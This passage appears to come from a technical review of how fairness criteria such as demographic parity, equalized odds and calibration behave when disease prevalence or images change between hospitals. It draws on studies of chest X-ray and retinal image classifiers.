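Asiaee and Aryan prove this for scores as well as decisions. Each group's ROC curve does not change, so any gap between the groups in true-positive or false-positive rates stays the same at every threshold.

This also preserves unfairness. The pneumonia model that uses sex missed every sick woman at both hospitals, so comparing true-positive rates in the training population would already have revealed the 80-percentage-point gap.

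Equal error rates also persist regardless of how the model reached them. If a hospital equalises them with separate thresholds for men and women, they stay equal at the second hospital, even though the scores behind the decisions are wrong there for both sexes.

### Parity in training can create a gap later

Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the model flags, which depends on prevalence. If $\pi_a$ is the prevalence in group $a$, the model flags

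$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a + (1-\pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a$$

Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women in a hospital's training population have pneumonia, and the hospital adjusts a model until it flags both sexes at the same rate. The table shows one such model.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.183 |
| Share flagged in training (prevalence 30% and 10%) | 0.245 | 0.245 |
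| Share flagged at the second hospital (prevalence 20% in both) | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The model flags 24.5% of women when only 10% are sick, so many of those flags must be false alarms. At the second hospital, it still flags 18.3% of healthy women, and there are twice as many sick women to flag. Men and women there are equally likely to have pneumonia, but the model flags women at a rate 13 percentage points higher than men.

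The model that ignores sex, by contrast, violates parity in training but flags 32% of both sexes at the second hospital, because equal error rates and equal prevalence together guarantee parity. A hospital that wants parity after the correlation has gone should therefore aim for equalized odds in training.

Could a model satisfy parity in both populations? Writing $\pi'_a$ for the new prevalence, Asiaee and Aryan show that this requires

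$$(\pi'_0-\pi_0)(\text{TPR}_0-\text{FPR}_0) = (\pi'_1-\pi_1)(\text{TPR}_1-\text{FPR}_1)$$

Each side is the change in the share of one group that the model flags. In the example, this share falls by 0.065 for men and rises by 0.062 for women. If overall prevalence and group sizes stay fixed, prevalence must rise in one group and fall in the other. The two sides then have opposite signs for any classifier that does better than guessing in both groups, so such a classifier cannot satisfy parity both before and after the correlation disappears.

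Predictive parity, which requires the same share of flagged patients to be sick in every group, also depends on prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged patient is sick are

$$\frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a} \times \frac{\text{TPR}_a}{\text{FPR}_a}$$

In training, 86% of the men and 33% of the women flagged by the model in the table are sick. At the second hospital, the percentages are 78% and 52%. A model could have equal percentages for both sexes in training only if its ratio of true-positive to false-positive rates differed between them enough to offset the difference in prevalence. Once that difference in prevalence disappeared, the ratios would still differ, so the percentages would become unequal. Calibration by group also depends on prevalence, which is why the scores of the model that uses sex were wrong at the second hospital.

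Asiaee and Aryan checked these predictions on synthetic data, varying the two groups' prevalences between 10% and 70% without changing the classifier. The equalized-odds gap (here the sum of the gaps in the two error rates) stayed at about 0.03. The parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2 and closely followed the formula.

### Conditions for other kinds of shift

So far, only prevalence has changed. Schrouff and colleagues use the environment variable $S$ to give conditions that cover any shift. These conditions come partly from *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019). In the table, $X$ stands for the classifier's inputs, and $Y \perp S \mid X$ means that for patients with the same inputs, the label has the same distribution in both environments.

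| What stays the same | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| Error rate among patients with the same inputs | $Y \perp S \mid X$ |
| Demographic parity gap | $X \perp S \mid A$ |
| Equalized-odds gap | $X \perp S \mid Y, A$ |

Under the condition for accuracy, the error rate for each kind of patient stays the same, but overall accuracy can still change if difficult cases become more common. To estimate the overall error at a new hospital, Singh and colleagues weight each training patient by $P(x \mid S=1)/P(x \mid S=0)$, which requires inputs from the new hospital but no labels.

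The next table applies the conditions to several shifts. "No" means the gap is not guaranteed to stay the same, though it can by coincidence.

| What changes | Same error for the same inputs? | Same parity gap? | Same equalized-odds gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence within groups, when the disease causes the image | No | No | Yes |
| Group sizes only | Generally only if the inputs reveal the group | Yes | Yes |
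| Image appearance, for instance because of a new scanner | No | No | No |
| Risk factors within groups, when the inputs cause the label | Yes | No | No |

The last row covers the earlier example in which blood pressure affects heart disease. A rule that flags everyone with high blood pressure at first finds 86% of the men who will develop heart disease and 50% of the women who will. After high blood pressure becomes equally common in both sexes, the rule finds 73% of each. The correlation between sex and disease disappears here too, but the equalized-odds gap changes. The guarantee for equalized odds therefore applies only to tasks in which the label causes the input.

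To keep a model both accurate and fair, Singh and colleagues looked for a set of inputs that meets both the accuracy condition and the relevant fairness condition. If no such set exists, their algorithm returns no model. The accuracy condition rules out any direct effect of the environment on the label, so the method cannot handle a vanishing correlation in an image task. The method suits problems such as a change in the mix of patients or an unreliable measurement.

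In one experiment, models predicted acute kidney injury in about 24,000 intensive-care patients. Half of the women were removed from the training data, and one blood test was deleted from the records of half the test patients. Models that never used this test predicted the injury better on the altered data. Adding an equalized-odds constraint in training then reduced the fairness violation by 47%, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients, fell by 0.8%.

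A hospital can check the parity condition with unlabelled data, because it involves only the inputs and the group. Checking the other two conditions requires diagnoses from the new hospital or outside knowledge of what has changed, because they involve the label. Real shifts can violate all three conditions at once, as Schrouff and colleagues found when they compared skin images from two countries.

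### Restoring parity when the new prevalence is known

A hospital that has to satisfy demographic parity can adjust its thresholds to the new population. Asiaee and Aryan's method first applies the odds correction given earlier to the probabilities in each group. It then considers a range of shares that the hospital might flag. For each share, it finds the threshold in each group that flags exactly that proportion of the new patients. It chooses the share with the lowest expected error,

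$$\sum_a P(A=a \mid S=1)\big[\pi'_a(1-\text{TPR}_a) + (1-\pi'_a)\,\text{FPR}_a\big]$$

Once the hospital knows or has estimated the new prevalence, it can calculate this without new labels, because the error rates come from the training population.

They tested the method on AdultCensus, where "prevalence" means the share of people with a high income and the groups are women and men. When resampling brought the prevalences close together, at 20% and 25%, the unadjusted model had a parity gap of 0.149. Adjustment reduced the gap to 0.004 and lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 85.0%. With prevalences of 15% and 40%, adjustment reduced the gap from 0.189 to 0.013 but lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. Parity should reduce accuracy only slightly when prevalence hardly differs. The unadjusted model's large gap at 20% and 25% suggests that the old association between sex and income was still affecting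 its predictions.

Parity had another drawback in a test on the synthetic data where the two groups' prevalences swapped from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. Adjustment cut the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 but raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.03 to 0.15. Choosing thresholds for parity without first correcting the probabilities reduced the parity gap almost as much, to 0.023. The correction does not change the order of patients within a group, so separate thresholds can produce the same decisions with or without it. The correction matters more for doctors who read the probabilities directly.

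### Equal risk whatever the correlation

Makar and D'Amour give a reason to want equalized odds that has nothing to do with fairness. They call a model risk-invariant if it has the same average loss in every population of a certain family. In this family, overall prevalence and the appearance of the images stay fixed, but the share of women among the sick and among the healthy can take any value. The average loss in any such population is

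$$R = \sum_{y} P(Y=y)\big[P(A=0 \mid Y=y)\,R_{0y} + P(A=1 \mid Y=y)\,R_{1y}\big]$$

where $R_{ay}$ is the average loss for patients in group $a$ with label $y$. These four losses are the same throughout the family. If a model satisfies separation, the version of equalized odds that applies to scores, its scores have the same distribution for sick men and sick women, so $R_{01} = R_{11}$. The same reasoning for healthy patients gives $R_{00} = R_{10}$. The mix of men and women then has no effect on the average.

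The two pneumonia models illustrate this. The table gives their average logarithmic loss in three populations with the same overall prevalence.

| Prevalence in men and women | Model uses sex | Model ignores sex |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% (training) | 0.350 | 0.374 |
| 20% and 20% (correlation gone) | 0.401 | 0.374 |
| 10% and 30% (correlation reversed) | 0.451 | 0.374 |

A constant loss can still be high. A model that gives every patient a probability of 0.20 has a loss of 0.500 in all three populations. Makar and D'Amour therefore also identify the best risk-invariant model. They prove that it predicts the diagnosis from the disease features alone and satisfies separation. It violates demographic parity in every population of the family where prevalence differs between the sexes, so requiring parity would rule it out.

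The proof that separation implies equal risk requires only that $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid Y, A)$ stay fixed. The result about the best model also requires that a model can recover the disease features from the image and that the attribute does not affect those features. If overall prevalence also changes, the error rates stay the same but the average loss changes, because sick patients have a much higher loss than healthy ones (1.12 versus 0.19 for the model that ignores sex).

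### A test on chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested their theory on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept 21,232 studies that showed either definite pneumonia or no abnormality at all, and used 70% of them for training and validation. They left out enough healthy women to create a strong correlation between sex and pneumonia. In the resulting training data, 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia were women, and 90% of those without it were men. This means 79% of the women and 5% of the men had pneumonia.

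The researchers made six test sets, each with 30% prevalence. The share of women among the sick, which always equalled the share of men among the healthy, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%. At 50%, sex and pneumonia are unrelated, and below that the correlation is reversed. They trained four kinds of model:

- an ordinary neural network
- a network with an MMD penalty on differences between all men and all women
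- a network with MMD penalties on differences among the sick and among the healthy
- a network with an MMD penalty across all patients, after weighting had removed the correlation between sex and pneumonia

The ordinary network ranked patients best when the correlation was as strong as in training, but became much worse as the correlation weakened and reversed. The unweighted penalty across all patients made the model rely on sex in the opposite direction, as expected from a method designed to give similar scores to two groups with prevalences of 79% and 5%. The separate penalties for sick and healthy patients reduced the reliance on sex but did not eliminate it. The model with the weighted penalty ranked patients somewhat worse under the training correlation, but was the best in the populations least like the training data.

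The researchers also compared fairness with robustness, which they measured as the difference between a model's highest and lowest average loss on the six test sets. Models with smaller equalized-odds gaps on the training distribution had more stable losses, but models with smaller parity gaps did not. The network with the unweighted penalty came closer to parity than the one with the weighted penalty, but its loss was less stable.

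In theory, separate penalties for sick and healthy patients should work as well as the weighted one. The difference in practice seems to come from noisy estimates. Training used batches of 64 patients, so a typical batch contained about 19 patients with pneumonia, only two of them men. Comparing two men with 17 women gives a very noisy estimate. The weighted penalty compares all the men in a batch with all the women. But it has to count each man with pneumonia 6.6 times, so a more extreme correlation could make it unstable too. Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the values of the separate penalties on training and validation data. If they differ a lot, the weighted method may be better.

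The experiment supports the theory in the setting the theory describes. Resampling one collection guarantees that $P(X \mid Y, A)$ stays the same, and excluding every other lung disease makes the task easier than real diagnosis. Makar and D'Amour trained 30 models and tried 30 settings, so they apparently trained only once per setting. Their error bars come from resampling the test patients and do not include variation between training runs.

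### Marginal and class-conditional invariance

Fair representation learning can aim for either demographic parity or equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues explain that marginal invariance implies demographic parity and class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds. They prove that class-conditional invariance still holds when prevalence within groups changes, while marginal invariance generally does not.

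Because it implies parity, marginal invariance also limits accuracy when prevalence differs. Let $e_a$ be the error rate in group $a$, and $q$ the share of each group that a model satisfying parity flags. A model that flags a share $q$ of a group in which a share $\pi_a$ is sick must be wrong about at least $|\pi_a - q|$ of the group. Adding these minimum errors for the two groups gives

$$e_0 + e_1 \geq |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

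In the pneumonia training data, the two error rates must therefore add up to at least 20 percentage points. The model in the parity example has error rates of 12.5% for men and 18.5% for women, a total of 31 points. The bound applies only to the total, so one group could bear all the errors.

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular data covered income, occupation, violent crime, credit default and reoffending. For each dataset, they used the natural prevalences, equalised them, or removed 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group with the lower prevalence. Their main method, fair normalizing flows, estimates the groups' distributions and learns transformations that bring them closer together. They ran training three times for each setting, producing 1,800 tabular models in total.

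When half of the positive cases among women, the group with lower prevalence, were removed from Dutch census data, marginal invariance cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01. But the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the AUC for predicting occupation fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The tabular results for class-conditional invariance are harder to interpret because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For the income data, the equalized-odds gap is 0.08 in the summary, down from 0.28 with ordinary training, but ranges from 0.41 to 0.48 in the individual runs.

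The chest X-ray results are more consistent. The tasks were to detect oedema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart in CheXpert images, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The researchers removed half of women's positive cases, which left oedema with a prevalence of about 31% in men and 21% in women, and an enlarged heart with about 16% and 9%. The calibration gap in the table is the difference between men and women in how far the average score is from the actual prevalence.

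| Task and training | AUC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Oedema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Oedema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Enlarged heart, marginal | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, class-conditional | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

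Each kind of invariance did best on the criterion it implies. Marginal invariance did less damage than on the Dutch data and halved the equalized-odds gap compared with ordinary training, perhaps partly because prevalence differed much less between the groups. The networks trained the ordinary way also seem to have relied on sex more than the difference in prevalence justified, so removing some information about sex brought the error rates closer together.

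Neither kind of invariance was exact. Other classifiers could still predict sex from the altered representations with an AUC of about 0.6. The adversarial methods DANN and CDANN removed far less information about sex, which remained predictable with an AUC of about 0.95 at the settings Parikh and colleagues report. Even so, DANN had a parity gap of only 0.07 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.03 for oedema, so small fairness gaps do not prove that a method has removed information about sex. If only prevalence then changes, the equalized-odds gap at the chosen threshold will stay the same, as it would for any fixed classifier.

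### What happened when prevalence changed

The training and test data in the chest X-ray experiments had the same skew, so those experiments do not test a shift. To test one, Parikh and colleagues trained models on tabular data with equal prevalence in both groups, then tested them on data with increasingly unequal prevalence.

| Type of invariance and gap measured | Equal prevalence | Most unequal prevalence |
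|---|---|---|
| Marginal, parity gap | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Class-conditional, equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Class-conditional, parity gap | 0.01 | 0.32 |

As the theory predicts, equalized odds held and parity did not. The class-conditional models ended up further from parity than the marginal ones. By the formula for the share flagged, a model with equal error rates has a parity gap of

$$|\pi_0 - \pi_1| \times (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

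so a more informative model moves further from parity as the prevalences diverge. A likely explanation for the result is that marginal invariance had removed more information about the label.

The test introduced a correlation, whereas this report concerns correlations that disappear. The theorem covers both changes because it assumes only that $P(X \mid Y, A)$ stays fixed. If a model satisfies equalized odds, a new correlation creates a parity gap and the loss of that correlation closes it. But if a model was trained to satisfy parity on correlated data, losing the correlation opens a gap.

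### The cost in calibration

Class-conditional invariance makes each value of the representation equally strong evidence of disease in both groups. If prevalence differs, the same evidence should give each group a different probability of disease, so the scores cannot be calibrated in both groups. The chest X-ray table shows the resulting calibration gaps. The pneumonia model that ignores sex has an even larger gap in training, where its average score is 7 percentage points too low for men and 7 too high for women.

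This drawback disappears when the correlation does. At the second hospital, the same model gives both sexes an average score of 20%, which is correct. If overall prevalence had changed too, a single correction for all patients would be enough.

A model can sometimes have both equal error rates and calibrated scores. The model with separate thresholds for men and women has both in training, because the thresholds change its decisions but not its scores. When the correlation disappears, its scores are no longer calibrated, while the class-conditional model's scores become calibrated.

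Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, question whether calibration by group is the right goal. Calibrating by group ties each group's scores to its prevalence in the training data, so the calibration fails when the prevalence changes. Kina and Petersen propose calibrating every group to one common prevalence, which removes the conflict between calibration and equal average scores across groups for patients with the same label. In the pneumonia example, a common prevalence of 20% changes the scores of 0.63 and 0.31 to 0.50 each.

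They tested the idea on a non-demographic shortcut. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Three quarters of the training patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with one quarter of those without the condition. An ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.995 on patients with both the disease and a drain or neither, but only 0.23 on patients with just one of the two. After recalibration to a common prevalence, the AUC was 0.73 for both groups.

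The recovery suggests that the network still contained useful information about the disease, and that the shortcut mostly affected how the final scores of patients with drains compared with those of patients without them. But the test set had only 100 images, and the hospital has to know each patient's group when it uses the model.

Kina and Petersen also propose a training penalty that equalises only the groups' average scores for each label. Parikh and colleagues tried a similar penalty on the Dutch data. The differences in average scores disappeared, but the equalized-odds gap was 0.06 to 0.08 at the stronger settings, compared with 0.055 for ordinary training. Two groups can have the same average score and still have different shares of patients above a threshold.

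### Hidden differences in severity

A diagnosis of "sick" covers mild and severe cases, and their mix may differ between groups. Suppose 50 of 100 men with pneumonia have a severe case, compared with 20 of 100 women, because women reach the hospital earlier. A representation that shows severity accurately violates class-conditional invariance, since severe cases are more common among the sick men. To satisfy it without altering the women's representations, an encoder would have to make 30 of the 50 severely ill men look like mild cases. Of the 80 men who then appeared to have mild pneumonia, 30 would be severely ill, compared with none of the 80 women. Parikh and colleagues warn of this effect, in which the same representation indicates different severity in the two groups.

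Equalized odds has a related problem. A model might detect 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, regardless of sex. If it finds 75% of sick men and 66% of sick women, it violates equalized odds even though it treats equally ill patients alike. If women at the second hospital arrive as late as men, the model will find 75% of them too. The guarantee for equalized odds assumes that $P(X \mid Y, A)$ is fixed, but in this case it would change, and the error rates would change with it.

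## Do models made fair at one hospital stay fair at another?

A second hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and different labelling rules. These differences change $P(X \mid Y, A)$, so error rates that were equal at the first hospital may not stay equal, and researchers have to test them again. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

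The collections differ greatly in diseases and patients. The table gives percentages of images, and a dash means the study had no such label for that collection. An effusion is fluid around the lungs.

| Collection | Images | No finding | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Enlarged heart | Aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 357,167 | 39.8 | 20.0 | 3.4 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0 | 38.6 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 16.0 |
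| NIH, Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8 | 11.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| SIIM, Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – | 28.4 | – | 0.9 |
| PadChest, Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 22.6 |
| VinDr, Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 22.6 | 5.1 |

The four tasks were to detect an effusion, a pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, or the absence of any finding. The sensitive attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. For each of the 16 task-attribute pairs, Yang and colleagues used six training methods: ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, DANN, CDANN, and a method that averages a network's parameters over the course of training. They tried 12 settings of each method, running each setting three times.

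Their main measure was the gap in underdiagnosis, which means missing illness in a sick patient. This gap is the difference in false-negative rates for the three diseases and in false-positive rates for "no finding", where a positive prediction means the patient looks healthy. They compared patients aged 80 to 100 with those aged 18 to 40, Black with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men.

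### Results at the training hospital

On new patients from MIMIC-CXR, ordinary networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. The gap for detecting an enlarged heart was about 20 points, and GroupDRO and DANN could close it while keeping a similar AUC. Resampling reduced the gaps for some tasks.

The fairer networks were worse in other ways. On the "no finding" task, networks with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had larger gaps in calibration, as theory predicts when prevalence differs between groups. The correlation between the two gaps ranged from −0.45 for sex and race combined to −0.85 for age. The fairer networks also had lower average precision, so more of the X-rays they ranked highly were false alarms.

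Yang and colleagues also froze the networks and trained a linear classifier to predict each patient's group from the representation. Networks for which this classifier was more accurate tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlations that Yang and colleagues highlight range from 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex to 0.82 for "no finding" and age.

### Results at other hospitals

The networks that ranked patients best in Boston also tended to rank them best elsewhere, but fairness was less consistent. For each pair of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the networks' fairness gaps on the Boston data (MIMIC-CXR) with their gaps on the external data. The correlation was at least 0.5 in eight of the 16 pairs, positive but below 0.5 in three, and negative in five.

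For effusion and age, the correlation between a network's fairness in Boston and its fairness on the external data was 0.98, so the fairest network in Boston was also one of the fairest elsewhere. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the external data.

These correlations come from a single test set that merges the five external collections. NIH supplies about 40% of the merged images of patients aged 18 to 40 but only about 1% of those of patients aged 80 or over, so a gap between young and old patients partly reflects differences between hospitals.

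When Lotfinia and colleagues combined patients from several hospitals, 40 of their 117 chest X-ray models ranked patients significantly better in some race groups than in others, but no model showed a significant difference within either hospital that recorded race.

### Where a new gap comes from

Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into the original gap and the change in each group's error rate. If $G$ is the error rate in group $a$ minus that in group $b$, and $\Delta$ is the change in a group's error rate between the two hospitals, then

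$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{old}} + \Delta_a - \Delta_b$$

In their example, an ordinary network was trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset to recognise X-rays with no finding. At Stanford, the rate at which it wrongly cleared sick patients was 0.1 percentage points lower for women than for men. On MIMIC-CXR, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left it 3.2 points higher for women (3.0 if calculated from the rounded figures). A fairness method applied at Stanford would have had almost no gap to remove.

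The formula also shows how a negative correlation can arise. Suppose several networks' miss rates at the first hospital are 0 to 10 percentage points higher for sick women than for sick men. At the second hospital, women's scans are clearer, and every network's miss rate for women falls by 10 points relative to its rate for men. The network that had a 10-point gap now has none, while the network that had no gap now has a miss rate 10 points higher for men. The networks with the largest gaps at the first hospital have the smallest at the second, although the move shifted every network's rates equally.

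The formula is true by definition, so it shows which group's results changed but not why. If only the prevalence within each group had changed and the threshold had stayed the same, both values of $\Delta$ would have been zero, apart from sampling error. In the CheXpert example, something else must have changed too.

### Networks that encode less about the patient

A hospital with data only from its own patients cannot measure a network's gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a network from such data. They first discarded any network whose AUC was more than 5% below the best ordinary network's. For each rule, they then measured how much larger the chosen network's external gap was than the smallest available for the same task, attribute and collection.

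There were 42 such combinations: 16 from CheXpert, eight each from NIH, PadChest and VinDr, and two from SIIM. Two rules that chose the network whose representation contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Yang and colleagues also picked the network from each training method that was fairest on the Boston data. Of these, the networks trained with DANN had the smallest average gap elsewhere.

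This result favours removing sensitive information, but it is less certain than the published p-values suggest. The p-value for DANN against ordinary training is about $10^{-117}$, which is smaller than a rank-sum test on 42 results per method can produce. Yang and colleagues evidently applied the test to 1,000 random resamples of the same results. If so, drawing more resamples would lower the p-value without adding evidence. The 42 results are also not independent, because many come from the same images.

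Choosing networks by what they encode also doesn't isolate the effect of encoding, because the networks differed in settings such as the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters, which affect how closely a network fits its training data. A network that fits the data less closely may encode less about everything, including the peculiarities of one hospital. DANN changes the encoding directly, so its result is better evidence that removing information helps.

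### Could incomplete removal explain the benefit?

When disease prevalence differs between groups, removing all information about a patient's group also removes signs of disease, but an adversary of moderate strength can leave those signs in place. DANN may have worked because it removed only some of the group information.

Yang and colleagues chose their networks in a way that would have favoured moderate removal. They tried 12 settings for each task and attribute, and their limit on AUC excluded networks that had lost much information about the disease. Jones and colleagues used a single adversary weight for all their datasets, so the two teams may disagree about removal partly because they removed different amounts.

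Parikh and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their DANN networks had small fairness gaps even though sex remained easy to predict. Yang and colleagues' networks may also have kept information that a linear classifier could not detect. The explanation remains untested. A direct test would vary the adversary's strength in small steps and record each group's error rates at a second hospital.

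### Fewer missed diagnoses or equally bad ones?

A smaller gap can result from levelling down. Suppose an ordinary network misses 20% of sick men and 30% of sick women at a new hospital, and a network trained with DANN misses 32% and 34%. The gap falls from ten percentage points to two, but more patients of both sexes go undiagnosed.

The comparison across the 42 combinations measures only gaps, so it can't rule out this outcome. The limit on AUC makes a severe loss less likely, and Yang and colleagues report that networks within the limit also performed satisfactorily on the external data. But a network can rank patients well and still, at the chosen threshold, miss many who have the disease. Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equal error rates often causes levelling down.

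Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2023), in *MEDFAIR*, cite evidence that large vision networks typically become more equal by performing worse for the group that had better results, and often for both groups. They suggest that the right measure depends on the decision. If patients compete for a few intensive-care beds, equality between groups matters in itself. Diagnosing one patient doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed, so they prefer to judge a diagnostic model by its results for the worst-off group.

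*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six mitigation strategies on the NIH collection. The spread of AUC between groups did not differ significantly across strategies (p = 0.32), but the AUC of the worst-off group did. It was lowest for a convolutional network that tries to neutralise demographic attributes in the images.

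### Several shifts at once

Yang and colleagues held nothing fixed between hospitals because they wanted conditions like those of real deployment. They tested whether prevalence and the images differed between collections, overall and within groups, and found significant differences for most groups. Their results therefore do not show what happens when only a correlation disappears.

Those tests also don't show whether the guarantee for equalized odds should have held. That depends on $P(X \mid Y, A)$, but Yang and colleagues tested $P(X \mid A)$, which mixes sick and healthy patients and so changes whenever prevalence changes.

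For the "no finding" task, $P(X \mid Y, A)$ almost certainly changed, even if each disease looks the same at both hospitals, because the mix of diseases among patients with a finding differs. These patients may have any of about a dozen findings, and effusions are about twice as common in CheXpert as in MIMIC-CXR.

The choice of threshold may also have affected the gaps. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, separately for each dataset, task, method and attribute. If they also did this for the external datasets, a difference in prevalence alone could change a gap, because the best threshold for F1 depends on prevalence.

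The choice of threshold can greatly affect how the pneumonia model that uses sex performs at a new hospital. On the training population, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.3 both give an F1 score of 0.615. At the second hospital, 0.3 still gives 0.615, but 0.4 gives only 0.444. With the threshold at 0.3, the model flags women with the shadow, who score 0.31. This reduces the gap in missed cases from 80 percentage points to zero without changing the model.

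In a separate check, Yang and colleagues resampled the test patients to balance age, race and disease. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained. This is not surprising, since error rates at a fixed threshold do not depend on prevalence. Some gaps may have shrunk because the resampling made the race groups equal in age.

### When only the images change

In *FairDomain*, Tian, Wen and colleagues (2024) changed the type of image while keeping the patients the same. Each of 10,000 people had two kinds of retinal image: an en face image, derived from a three-dimensional scan, and an image from a scanning laser ophthalmoscope. The researchers trained a network to detect glaucoma in the en face images and tested it on both kinds. Any correlation between race and glaucoma stayed the same because the patients did. This is the opposite of a vanishing correlation, in which the mix of patients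 changes but the images of each kind of patient do not.

| Patients | AUC, en face images | AUC, laser images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.803 | 0.537 |
| Asian | 0.788 | 0.555 |
| Black | 0.730 | 0.511 |
| White | 0.815 | 0.524 |
| Largest gap between races | 0.085 | 0.044 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that disparities generally get worse when the type of image changes. In their glaucoma results, however, the gap between the races roughly halved, as did the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients. No group benefited, because the network had become little better than guessing for all of them. Some of their other results fit the conclusion better. When the task was to outline the optic cup, a hollow in the optic nerve that grows with glaucoma, accuracy fell and the difference between the races nearly doubled.

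GroupDRO did not help with the glaucoma task, where its AUC on the laser images was 0.530. This is expected, because the method does not prepare a model for changes in the images. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in different training environments, reached 0.672, with AUCs for the three races within 0.01 of one another.

Tian and colleagues also developed a module that gives the network the patient's group instead of hiding it. Adding the module to invariant risk minimisation raised the AUC from 0.677 to 0.693 for Black patients, from 0.672 to 0.680 for white patients and from 0.668 to 0.679 for Asian patients. These gains are much smaller than the gain from handling the new images better. If the images have changed, removing information about race does not address the main problem.

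### A benchmark in which no method beat ordinary training

Before the study by Yang and colleagues, Zong and colleagues compared ordinary training with ten alternatives on ten medical image datasets. They trained more than 7,000 models, including several that hide the sensitive attribute from the representation. For tests on outside data, they used CheXpert with MIMIC-CXR, and brain scans from MRI machines with two magnetic field strengths.

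No fairness method was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-off group or the gap between groups. This was true both on data from the same source as the training data and on outside data. Some methods ranked above ordinary training on same-source data but below it on outside data.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of DANN, because Zong and colleagues compared gaps in AUC, while Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues found differences between race groups mainly in error rates, and a method can't do much to narrow an AUC gap that is already small.

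The benchmark also used a demanding statistical test. It ranked the methods on each combination of dataset and attribute and compared their average ranks, so a method had to do well on many different problems to pass. Some of the datasets were also tiny, including one of the two sets of brain scans, which had only 110 images. The lack of a significant winner therefore doesn't show that all the methods were equally good.

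SWAD, which averages a network's parameters from many points in training and ignores sensitive attributes, had the best average rank for both overall and worst-group AUC. Zong and colleagues suggest it did well because it does not assume any particular source of bias. They also note that such methods can improve results for every group while widening the gap between groups, the opposite of levelling down.

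Model selection can matter as much as training. Zong and colleagues applied three selection rules to models from ordinary training. Choosing the model that performed best for the worst-off group gave a significantly higher worst-group AUC than choosing for overall performance, without a significant loss in overall AUC.

### Adding synthetic images to the training data

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the training data by adding synthetic images to the real ones before training a classifier. To make these images, they trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce new images by removing noise step by step.

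If the diffusion model can produce images for a given diagnosis and group, developers can generate equal numbers of images of men and women with each condition. This removes the correlation between sex and diagnosis from the synthetic data, much as reweighting does, but with new images instead of larger weights on existing ones. The model still learns from the existing scans what each group looks like, so it can repeat any bias in those scans.

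For chest X-rays, Ktena and colleagues trained on 201,055 CheXpert images and tested on 17,723 from NIH. Synthetic images raised the average test AUC across five conditions by 5.2% and reduced the gap between men and women by 44.6%, both relative to the baseline. Since the average rose and the gap shrank, the group that was behind must have gained, so levelling down does not explain the smaller gap.

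Removing a correlation may not explain it either. In this comparison, the diffusion model received only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex, so the researchers could not use it to balance the sexes. More varied training images may have helped the classifier learn signs of disease that also hold at other hospitals.

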